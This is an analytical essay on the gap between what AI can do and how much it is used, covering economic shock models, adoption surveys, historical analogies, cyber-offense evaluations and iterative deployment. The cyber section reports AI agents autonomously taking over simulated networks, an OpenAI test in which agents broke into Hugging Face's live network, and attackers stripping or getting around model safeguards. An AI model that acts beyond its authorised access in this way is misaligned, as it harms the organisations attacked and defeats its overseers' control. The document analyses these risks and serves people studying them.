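The numbers are only illustrations. A U of 5% is near the top of estimates of the share of working time Americans spent using generative AI in late 2024, though time spent using AI isn't the same as work done by AI. Nobody has measured P, and the two explanations for the gap imply different values. If firms are simply slow, P could be 40%, and a jump in the closing rate from 0.1 to 0.5 would shift 14% of all work to AI within a year. If benchmarks overstate ability, P could be only 10%, and the same jump would shift 2%. An abrupt change needs both a large unused stock and a jump in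 the closing rate.

Slow adoption makes a later shock larger because the unused share builds up in the meantime. Suppose P rises by 5 points a year from 40%. At a closing rate of 0.1, the unused share grows from 35 points to about 40 over four years. At 0.5, it shrinks to about 13. If the closing rate in the slow economy then jumps from 0.1 to 0.5, U starts growing by 20 points a year, compared with about 7 in an economy where the rate was 0.5 all along.

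P can also jump while the closing rate stays the same. This is the mixed case, where firms hold back because the tools lack some ability. If a new model raised P from 10% to 40%, U would grow seven times as fast as before, but at a closing rate of 0.1 that is only 3.5 points a year.

### What could make firms catch up suddenly

The best-known argument for a sudden catch-up comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In the *From GPT-4 to AGI* chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he compared GPT-4 to a smart new employee five minutes after arriving, who has read none of the company's documents and met none of the team. Firms can get value from such a model only by rebuilding their workflows around it, which is slow. A "drop-in remote worker" that could read the company's files, join calls, use ordinary software and work alone for weeks would need much less preparation.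 Aschenbrenner thought developers might build this worker before firms had finished adapting to the weaker models. He predicted a "sonic boom" in the commercial use of AI, in which its economic value would jump because firms would go from barely using AI to using a system that needs little integration.

The argument depends on which of two processes finishes first, and Aschenbrenner didn't estimate how long firms would take. He called the outcome plausible and expected the remote worker by about 2027. Agents have since become much better at long coding tasks, but they are far weaker at using ordinary software through a screen, which he considered the most straightforward part. Some integration work would also remain, such as deciding which customer data the remote worker may see and who is liable for its mistakes. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that regulation and social choices could slow its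 use in medicine and law.

Gaining one last skill could have a similar effect, even if AI became no easier to install. Suppose a job consists of ten equally long tasks and AI can do nine. Learning the tenth raises the share of tasks AI can do by only 10 percentage points, but it allows AI to do the whole job without a person.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reports two benchmark results that fit this picture. On OpenAI's GDPval, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as equal to or better than a professional's 83% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects that take people several days, the best system in March 2026 matched the human standard on 4.17% of projects. The benchmarks contain different work and the leading systems differed, so the contrast doesn't isolate one missing skill, but it suggests that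 AI could do many well-specified tasks and hardly any whole projects.

If AI lacks a different skill in each occupation, it will automate them at different times, and the total number of automated jobs will rise smoothly. A general shock would require a single missing skill that prevents AI from doing most jobs. Learning on the job, the missing skill Patel proposes, would qualify.

New firms could also speed up adoption, because a firm that starts with AI has no old workflows to replace. Incumbents would then lose customers even if they never reorganised. Tawil lists competition from "AI-first" businesses among the reasons some people expect rapid layoffs. There are early signs of a related effect in software, where sellers can lose sales to customers who build their own tools, however well the sellers use AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports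 a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. In it, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Still, new firms need time to grow. One that starts with 1% of a market and doubles its share every year has 32% after five years, and a new bank or hospital needs a licence before it can start.

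Recessions could lead many firms to adopt AI at once. Reorganising interrupts production, but a firm loses less from the interruption when orders are down, and managers who have to cut costs may try automation they had put off. Earlier automation provides a precedent. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that almost all the loss of routine jobs in the United States since the 1980s happened during downturns.

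A recession would also make AI's effect hard to identify. Tawil cites a Stanford estimate from November 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. But *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a study by Morgan Frank and colleagues that found hiring for such entry-level jobs weakening in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Nearly half of the 16% fall had happened by June 2023. Frank's team doubts that firms could have automated hundreds of thousands of jobs in a few months, and thinks higher interest rates and cuts by technology companies after the pandemic hiring boom are more likely causes. Companies also have a reason to blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice the Global Governance Institute's commentary calls "AI washing".

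### What spreads the change out

Even if every firm switches to AI abruptly, the economy changes gradually unless they switch at the same time. Suppose firms that together account for 35 points of unused potential each catch up overnight, but on dates spread evenly over ten years. U then rises by 3.5 points a year, the same as in the slow case in the table.

Firms differ in size, so AI becomes worth buying at different times. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises a study that estimated this for computer vision, in which software interprets images. The researchers identified 414 work tasks that the software could do, asked people who do them how accurate a system would have to be, and compared the cost of building it with the wages it would save. In a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year, checking ingredients takes about 6% of their time. Automating those checks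 would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. Across the economy, only 23% of the wages paid for these tasks went to work that was worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

The study also found that the cost of AI has to fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise linearly, so steadily falling prices would make automation spread gradually. But the study also shows how automation could jump. If suppliers sold ready-made systems to whole industries at competitive prices, automation would be cheaper than people for up to 88% of the pay for vision tasks, rather than 23%. Language models are closer to this arrangement, because one general model already serves many customers. The 23% figure may therefore be too low for office work today, and it is also based on 2022 wages.

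Computing power also limits how fast U can rise. The world's stock of AI computing power has been doubling about every seven months. If the same fraction of it serves customers and each task needs as much computing as now, raising U from 5% to 40% takes three doublings, or 21 months. That is about 20 points a year, so the supply of computing power would allow the fast case in the table but not one several times faster. The assumption about each task is shaky, because agents that work for hours use a lot of computing power, while better software keeps reducing what a given task needs. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had already limited their use of AI.

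The economist Mohamed El-Erian adds that the money for more data centres may become harder to raise. He argued in September 2026 that borrowing by the large technology companies had helped push up interest rates, including on mortgages, and that data centres had raised electricity prices in some regions. Both increases give politicians a reason to slow construction.

The need to check AI's work also slows adoption, even when errors are rare. Licensing laws keep people in some professions regardless of what AI can do, and some customers prefer a person. These obstacles lower both P and the closing rate, because the usable stock never included work that AI could do but isn't allowed to do.

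### How long electricity and computers took

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories around 1900, and took about two more decades to reach half. That is a little over two percentage points a year, slower than the slow case in the table. Factories at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's station opened.

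Computers took less time. IBM shipped its first personal computer in 1981, and by 1987 American businesses were buying computers by the million without any visible gain in productivity, as HB Wealth's *Technological Revolutions Part 2* (2026) recounts. That year the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The Global Governance Institute puts the delay at fifteen years. That fits if the count starts with IBM's machine, since American productivity growth picked up around 1995, only eight years after Solow's remark.

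Both technologies brought faster gains after a long delay, but each time the gains were spread over about a decade. These cases suggest that an overhang leads to a boom rather than a shock, but there are only two of them, and AI differs from both. Firms don't need new buildings to use AI, they can reach it through computers they already own, and it can do some of the installation work itself.

National averages can also hide a shock to one group. Tawil gives the example of hand-weaving in the early nineteenth century, where wages and employment fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread. Many thousands of artisans lost their work while most of the economy carried on. AI could cause a similar collapse among translators or junior programmers, for example, and hardly change national averages.

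Some of the apparent delay comes from how statisticians measure output. When a firm adopts a new technology, its staff spend time on training and redesigning processes. The statistics mostly don't count this investment as output, so measured productivity falls at first and rises later when the new processes raise output. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with an output of 100 moves 5% of its staff to redesigning its processes, and the redesign later raises output to 110. Measured output falls from 100 to 95, then rises to 110. That rise is a gain of about 16%, although output is only 10% above where it started. A sudden jump in productivity figures could therefore come partly from reorganisation that began years earlier, without any jump in adoption that year.

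### How much firms use AI now

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about producing goods or services, but it now asks about any business function, which can include simple tasks such as drafting emails. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms had used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, as had 37% of firms with at least 250 employees. The overall share therefore rose by at most three percentage points in half a year.

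At that pace, use would grow by no more than about six points a year, which corresponds to a closing rate of under 0.1 if all firms eventually adopt AI. Firms' stated plans have been a rough guide to what they do. About 9% said at the beginning of 2025 that they would use AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June matched this, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that firms' answers in the winter of 2025–26 implied 22% adoption within six months. The share had not risen above 20% by May. A surge might therefore show up in firms' plans first, unless it came from a new model that surprised them too.

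The share of firms that use AI shows little about U, however, because a shop that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that has automated its claims department. If every firm in the country used AI for 5% of its work, the share would be 100% and U would be 5%. U could then rise to 40% without any change in the share. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also counts the business functions in which firms use AI, and finds that 57% of the firms that use it do so in three or fewer.

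The count also depends heavily on the question and on who answers it. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the old Census question and weighted firms by employment, so a firm with 1,000 workers counts 100 times as much as a firm with ten. It estimated that use had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares firms with individual workers. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a survey in which economists questioned executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 business owners who had attended the bank's own training programme. The table compares their American figures.

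| What the survey counted | When | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms weighted by employment, old Census question | Autumn 2025 | 11% | Mint |
| Firms, new Census question | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Firms weighted by employment, new Census question | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers using generative AI at work | Nov 2025 | about 41% | Allen |
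| Firms, as reported by executives | Winter 2025–26 | 78% | @IT |
| Small businesses in Goldman Sachs' programme | Aug 2026 | 86% | The Tribune |

The first and third rows are only weeks apart, so most of the apparent tripling must come from the new wording. Joining the two series would show a surge in adoption that didn't happen.

The surveys agree much more closely on how deeply businesses use AI and how it affects them. Only 15% of businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations, and 84% of those using it reported no change in their workforce. In the four-country survey, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and around nine in ten firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, so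 the people who would have to order a rapid catch-up weren't planning one.

McKinsey's figures show more movement at large companies. 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, meaning using them beyond pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. If all large companies eventually scale agents, their closing rate is about 0.2 a year, more than twice the rate in the Census figures. The smaller companies' rate is zero. But these are still counts of organisations, including any that have scaled agents in only one function.

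Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025, although 80% said that AI had made them personally more productive. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only about half that share reported a reduction when the year was over. In 2026, the share expecting a reduction rose to 39%.

We would expect flat profits if the tools don't work well enough, but also if firms haven't yet reorganised around them. Profits could also stay flat despite a large gain, because competition leads firms to pass savings on to customers. McKinsey favours the reorganisation explanation, but it sells advice on reorganisation, which makes its view somewhat weaker evidence.

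### Models of abrupt displacement

The most detailed published model of an AI shock is a stress test by a single researcher. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, starts from a firm that replaces workers with AI to save money. If many firms do this, workers as a group have less to spend, sales fall, and the pressure on profits pushes firms to automate more. New kinds of work pull in the other direction. In simplified form,

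change in labour's share of income = −d × f − β × π + ρ

Here d is the share of automatable tasks that firms have automated, f is how strongly AI replaces labour in them, π is the shortfall in demand, β is how strongly firms respond to it, and ρ is the rate at which new tasks for people appear. The shock is worse if AI replaces well-paid office workers, because the top fifth of American earners account for 47% to 65% of consumer spending.

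In Chen's model, consumption falls by 5% to 12% over ten years if AI capability grows by 20% a year and the government does not respond. Consumption fell by 5% in the recession of 2007 to 2009. Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with randomly varied assumptions. In the median run, new tasks absorbed the displaced work and nothing dramatic happened. In about 14% of runs, demand fell short by more than 30%.

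That 14% depends on the ranges Chen chose for the assumptions, so it is not the probability of a crisis. Chen calls the paper "a stress test, not a forecast". The Global Governance Institute's commentary makes a related mistake with a different 14%, which it compares to the chance of a plane crashing. That figure appears to be the economists' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030 in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, and those economists expected growth to rise under rapid progress.

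Several of Chen's assumptions make a crisis more likely. Owners of capital spend only 15% of their income in the model, though Chen cites estimates of 30% to 40%. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve with a speed of 2.0. If that is a yearly rate, like the model's other rates, adoption goes from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in 2.2 years. Chen therefore assumes a jump in the closing rate rather than explaining it.

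The paper's formula and its simulations also don't seem to match. Without new tasks, the growth rate of AI capability above which displacement feeds on itself is

(1 − βc) / (βc) × f′

where c is the share of their income that workers spend and f′ measures how sensitive displacement is to AI's growth. Chen's values of 0.30 for β, 0.85 for c and 0.15 for f′ give a threshold of 44% a year, and new tasks only raise it. Yet Chen presents the extreme scenario, with growth of 40%, as an example of runaway displacement.

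The evidence for the mechanism is also thin. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, those more exposed to AI had slower wage growth between 2019 and 2023, but also between 2015 and 2019, before the technology existed. Chance could explain the remaining difference. Employment growth showed no clear relationship with exposure.

In *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, the think tank CFG proposed a simpler scenario for the European Union, in which half of all knowledge work becomes automatable within three to five years instead of 20 to 25. CFG asks governments to test their institutions against this scenario and says it isn't a prediction. The scenario covers only what AI could do, so it specifies P but not U. If P for knowledge work rose evenly from zero to 50% over four years, firms with a closing rate of 0.1 would have automated about 9% of it by the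 end, and firms with a rate of 0.5 about 28%. Both would be large changes, but only the faster one would come close to the shock CFG describes.

The computer vision study reaches a milder result with a model that does include firms' decisions. It projects an initial burst of automation as firms take up tasks that are already profitable to automate, then a slower phase in which AI eliminates fewer jobs each year than the economy normally loses anyway. The burst is a small version of the overhang, because the work was worth automating before firms automated it. But the slow phase depends on costs falling steadily. A system that any firm could use without custom work would break that assumption, and the study doesn't estimate how likely such a system is, nor do Chen and CFG.

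If a shock did begin, it might be hard to see at first. Chen expects firms to leave new posts unfilled before they hold down wages or lay people off. This would first hurt people who had not yet been hired, and a job that is never advertised produces no redundancy notice or claim for unemployment benefit. Employers also hire less when they are nervous about interest rates, so a fall in hiring would be hard to attribute to AI.

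## Could unused AI capability shift security or national power suddenly?

Security could suffer a sudden shock even if the economy never does, because a few fast users are enough to cause one. The overhang model assumed that all firms close the gap at the same rate, but in security the rates differ, and one side can exploit the other's delay. Attackers can put a new AI capability to use within weeks, while the hospitals and power companies they attack may need years to protect themselves. In security, the overhang is this difference in speed, which is clearest in cyberattacks.

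### Why attackers move faster than defenders

A criminal group skips most of the steps that slow a firm's adoption of AI, such as getting approval, settling who is liable for mistakes and keeping customers' trust. If its agent fails nine times out of ten, the group mostly loses computing time. A small unit in a state's intelligence service answers to superiors and works within a budget, but has few people to retrain and can start using a model almost as quickly as the AI companies do.

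Hospitals, utilities and ministries are at the other extreme. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that energy companies still run systems nobody meant to connect to the internet, and that some industrial equipment can't support modern security controls. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways. It now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A hospital that updates its systems once a month can't work that fast just by buying a better tool.

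Defenders can use the same models as attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried several on its own systems and found that every one discovered flaws worth fixing. Finding flaws is therefore becoming quick for both sides, and defenders lose time mainly on repairs. Governments are slow too. A British bill to toughen security rules for health, energy and water was still not law in early December 2026, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

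### What AISI measured

AISI estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks in much the same way as METR does for software. In November 2025, it estimated that the 80% time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. Two models from April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether a faster trend had begun. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested ten security professionals for comparison, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

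This suite is also nearly saturated. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits how many tokens each model may use so that it can compare old and new models, but the results therefore understate what the newer ones can do.

Simulated company networks are a harder test. The model starts with some access to the network and has to take control of it without human help. The first network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it and completed an average of 22 steps across its ten attempts. Zero Energy, a later network, has stronger security and no deliberately planted route through it. The table combines these results with those in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra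 and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and the run counts in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weak defences) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
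| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (stronger defences) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The simulated network Zero Energy took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The findings may understate the models' skill, but the test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them more access than AISI intended, and no human defenders were watching. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated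 network might be more secure than many real ones. That matters more for a forecast of harm, because attackers can choose weak targets.

### How long defenders have

The most capable models are closed, so people can use them only through the developer, which can monitor and ban users. But anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Its safeguards are often easy to remove, and the developer can't withdraw it. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have to prepare.

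Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months in general ability. For cyber tasks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched the best closed models from February on short tasks. On simulated networks, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it tested few networks. A full-length run on a network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model.

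Open-weight models may take longer to catch up with the large jumps of 2026, because AISI measured their lag using models that matched closed ones from before Mythos Preview. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models may reach abilities similar to the Astra models' in 2027.

Suppose that defenders start work when a closed model appears. Their exposure is then

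exposure = F − L − A

where F is the number of months they need to protect themselves, L is the open-weight lag and A is the time attackers need to start using the open model. With A at one month and L at four to seven, a software company that needs three months is never exposed. A hospital group that needs two years is exposed for 16 to 19 months. Developers can lengthen L by giving defenders a new model before anyone else, but an attacker who gets around a closed model's safeguards, or a state with comparable models of its own, doesn't have to wait for L at all.

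### If the scores are too high

If scores overstate cyber ability sevenfold, then at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, any given ability arrives 13 months later than the scores suggest. The hospital group would then be exposed for three to six months if it starts work when the high score first appears, but for the full 16 to 19 months if it waits until the ability is real.

METR's figure of seven is probably too high for cyberattacks, because it reflects maintainers' standards for code, which attackers don't have to meet. But results fall when the tests become more realistic. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model succeeded on 39% of hard tasks on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on none at the highest level. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze and so a weak source, reports that the model scored 100% on a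 public benchmark of known flaws but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws discovered in the previous three months.

Low reliability also protects defenders less than it protects jobs. A firm usually needs an agent to be right nearly every time, whereas an attacker can try many targets. At three successes in ten, an attacker who tries ten separate networks has a 97% chance of at least one success. If real defences cut the rate to one in a hundred, the attacker would need about 69 attempts for a 50% chance. Mathur reports a median cost of $168 for each successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, 69 attempts would cost less than $12,000.

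This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but they often aren't. GPT-5, for example, failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt. A model that can't get past one kind of defence will fail against every network that uses it, and its failures may alert their operators. The gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance therefore protects defenders much more if real defences stop the models altogether than if they only make the models unreliable.

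Some of the ability carries over to real systems. In July 2026, an OpenAI test went wrong and AI agents broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites this as an attack that AI carried out by itself. According to ITPro, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. However, "AI-assisted" can cover anything from a well-written fraudulent email to an autonomous break-in, and organisations may report more attacks when the subject is in the news.

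### Does the best AI give a country a sudden lead?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted the "sonic boom" in commercial use, made a similar argument about war in *Situational Awareness*. He compared a lead in superintelligence to the first Gulf War, in which better technology let the American-led coalition defeat Iraq's large army with few losses. He thought a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, because AI would research and develop new weapons and operate them.

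Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than by leading in new industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy by using machine tools across many industries. In the 1980s, Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States was quicker to put computers to use. Ding attributes much of the difference to training, which gave the successful country more ordinary engineers who could apply the technology, though not necessarily the best inventors.

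Ding and Allan Dafoe extended this argument to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), using electricity as their main case. They concluded that the military effects of general-purpose technologies are broad but delayed, and favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology. A narrower invention can take effect much faster. The United States used the atomic bomb in war three weeks after first testing it, without having to reorganise most of its armed forces.

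The two arguments cover different periods. Ding explains economic leadership over decades, and Aschenbrenner is concerned with a few years in which AI could improve extremely fast. Both depend on whether a country can put a lead to use before its rivals catch up. Under the overhang model, the share of a new capability that an organisation puts to use during a lead is

share used = 1 − e^(−a × T)

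where a is the closing rate and T is the length of the lead in years. Take six months, which is within AISI's range for the open-weight lag. An army with a closing rate of 0.1 would be using 5% of the new capability when its rival caught up, and one with a rate of 0.5 would be using 22%. A small cyber unit that takes a month on average to adopt a model would be using nearly all of it.

The open-weight lag is a reasonable, though indirect, measure of the United States' lead over China, because Chinese companies made both of the open-weight models that AISI tested. It may understate that lead if American companies keep their best models private, and it doesn't measure which country has more computing power to run models.

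### How quickly armed forces have adopted AI

The American armed forces are a fair test of Aschenbrenner's argument, because American companies have had the best models throughout. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December 2025, it opened GenAI.mil, a service that offers commercial AI models to about three million staff. By then, 33 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, any rival could download an open-weight model better than GPT-4. Giving staff access to a chatbot also changes an army far less than reorganising it around AI would, so this looks more like the slow spread that Ding and Dafoe describe.

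The war in Ukraine shows that armies can adopt AI in far less time than the decades in Ding's historical cases. Kateryna Bondar (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Ukraine has no leading AI company, but it could adopt the software quickly because soldiers tried new versions in combat and told the makers what had gone wrong, which fits Ding's emphasis on users. People still made most of the decisions, though, and the gain didn't produce a lasting lead because Russia developed similar drones.

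State hacking comes closest to showing that unused AI capability could give one country a sudden lead. Booz Allen reports that in autumn 2025 Anthropic discovered a large espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely. By mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese groups had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in another Asian country. Booz Allen sells security services and wants the United States to build "cyber overmatch", so it has a commercial interest in emphasizing the threat. But its own tests found meaningful offensive ability in both American and Chinese models, which is evidence against a large American lead.

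A country can also have the best models and still be easy to attack. If its hospitals can't repair their systems, a skilled cyber unit doesn't protect them. Ding's argument holds for defence even in the short run, because security depends on how widely a country has spread the technology and the people who can maintain it.

### When a strategic shock could come first

A serious attack needs one capable group and a few badly protected targets, whereas an abrupt economic shock needs thousands of firms to change at about the same time. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, November 2026) describes remarkable progress in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity but modest effects on most other professions. Lee doesn't expect AI to cause massive disruption in those professions in 2027 or 2028. If he is right, cyberattacks are among the few areas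 where AI could become highly capable well before most of the economy has changed.

A strategic shock would therefore come first if three conditions held at once: AI could successfully attack ordinary, poorly maintained networks, though not necessarily the best-defended ones; attackers had access to it through open-weight models, weak safeguards or a state's own systems; and the organisations they attacked were still making repairs. If AISI's expectation for open-weight models is right, all three could hold at some point in 2027.

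The NCSC considers it highly likely that criminals or states will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. Ransomware attackers lock an organisation out of its systems and demand payment. States may do more damage than criminals because they can wait until a crisis to use their access. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and linked about three quarters of them to states, as Fakti.bg's *Прогнозират AI атаки срещу критичната инфраструктура на Острова до 2028 г* reports. One such attack would be an emergency but might not change the balance of power. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile groups faster, more efficient and able to operate on a larger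 scale, without changing their goals.

A lasting shift in national power is harder to bring about. The leading country would have to use its advantage within months, which so far only small units seem able to do, or its lead would have to keep growing, which a self-sustaining loop in AI research could cause. The lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but those measurements came too early to show whether the Astra models have reversed that trend.

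## Can developers still learn from deployment when capability runs ahead of use?

Holding back a dangerous model gives hospitals and power companies time to repair their systems, but fewer people find out how the model fails. AI companies have relied on those discoveries for years through iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems in steps so that developers and society can learn from each one before the next. When few people use a new ability, developers can still learn about its frequent failures but little about the rare ones. If the model never leaves the company, they also can't see how outsiders would misuse it or how institutions would adapt.

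### The case for releasing in steps

OpenAI has made the fullest argument that developers learn from deployment. Two years after it first let outside developers use GPT-3, it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. It also reported learning from real use where its own tests fell short.

OpenAI turned this experience into a general plan in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). Releasing successively stronger systems would teach the company how to operate them while the stakes were relatively low, and would give governments and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write rules. It would also correct forecasts, since most expert predictions had been wrong so far. OpenAI wanted to avoid "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which the first very powerful system arrives before anyone has practised on weaker ones. *Our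 approach to AI safety* (2023) added that there is a limit to what a company can learn in a laboratory. OpenAI planned to release each system to a steadily broadening group and watch for misuse through its own services.

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explained that it used to expect human-level AI to arrive as a sudden jump. On that view, it made sense to treat weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, and the company at first held back its early model GPT-2. It now expects continuous progress, so it thinks the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

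The Decoder pointed out that this philosophy fits OpenAI's commercial strategy. A convenient argument can still be right, but this one needs several assumptions:

- People use new abilities soon enough, and often enough, for failures to appear.
- Somebody notices the failures and tells the developer.
- The next system fails in roughly the same ways as the current one.
- Early failures are small enough to recover from.
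- The developer fixes what it has learned about before it releases something stronger.

OpenAI itself has hedged some of these claims. It calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for systems trained differently. In 2023 it wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and risks of deployment shifted. It has also said it may limit some models to trusted users, or release tools a model has developed instead of the model itself.

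In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi raises a problem for the assumption that failures carry over. He expects people to take the human out of the loop as soon as the human stops contributing, because competitors will do the same. If he is right, a developer could learn a lot about supervised agents and then find that most of its customers have stopped supervising them.

The gap between ability and use threatens the first assumption most directly, and it can do so in two ways.

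### Unused abilities and unreleased models

People may use a released system for much less than it can do. The developer then gets plenty of feedback about popular uses and hardly any about the rest. OpenAI's "thinking" models were in this position for almost a year.

A company may also hold back its strongest system or let only its own staff use it. Staff may use it heavily, but they are experts who want it to work and have no reason to use it for fraud. They also correct it as they go. Fortune (2026) reported that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers there hand over very little high-level planning to agents. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a small business lets an agent run its accounts and nobody can check the result.

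| What a developer could learn | Released but little used | Used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent failures | Yes, for popular uses | Yes, for the work its staff do |
| Rare failures | Only for popular uses | Hardly at all |
| Misuse by strangers | Partly, since attackers are often early users | No |
| How institutions adapt | Slowly, from the few that have changed their work | No |

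Slow adoption by firms explains only the middle column. Restricted release is the developer's decision, and developers restrict the models they consider most dangerous, so they get the least outside feedback on those models.

If benchmarks overstate what released models can do, the models' unused abilities would be less of a concern. When people ignore an ability because it doesn't work, a later surge in use would expose little. The concern returns when a newer model gains the ability, because its developer has few past failures to learn from.

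### What an absence of failures can prove

Suppose that a certain failure happens in a share p of uses, independently each time. The chance of seeing none in n uses is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%, which for large n is

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If nobody has seen the failure in 100,000 uses, a developer can rule out rates above about 1 in 33,000 but can't rule out anything lower. The last column of the table shows how many failures a rate at the upper bound would produce if use later rose to 10 million a day.

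| Uses so far without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 300 |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 3 |

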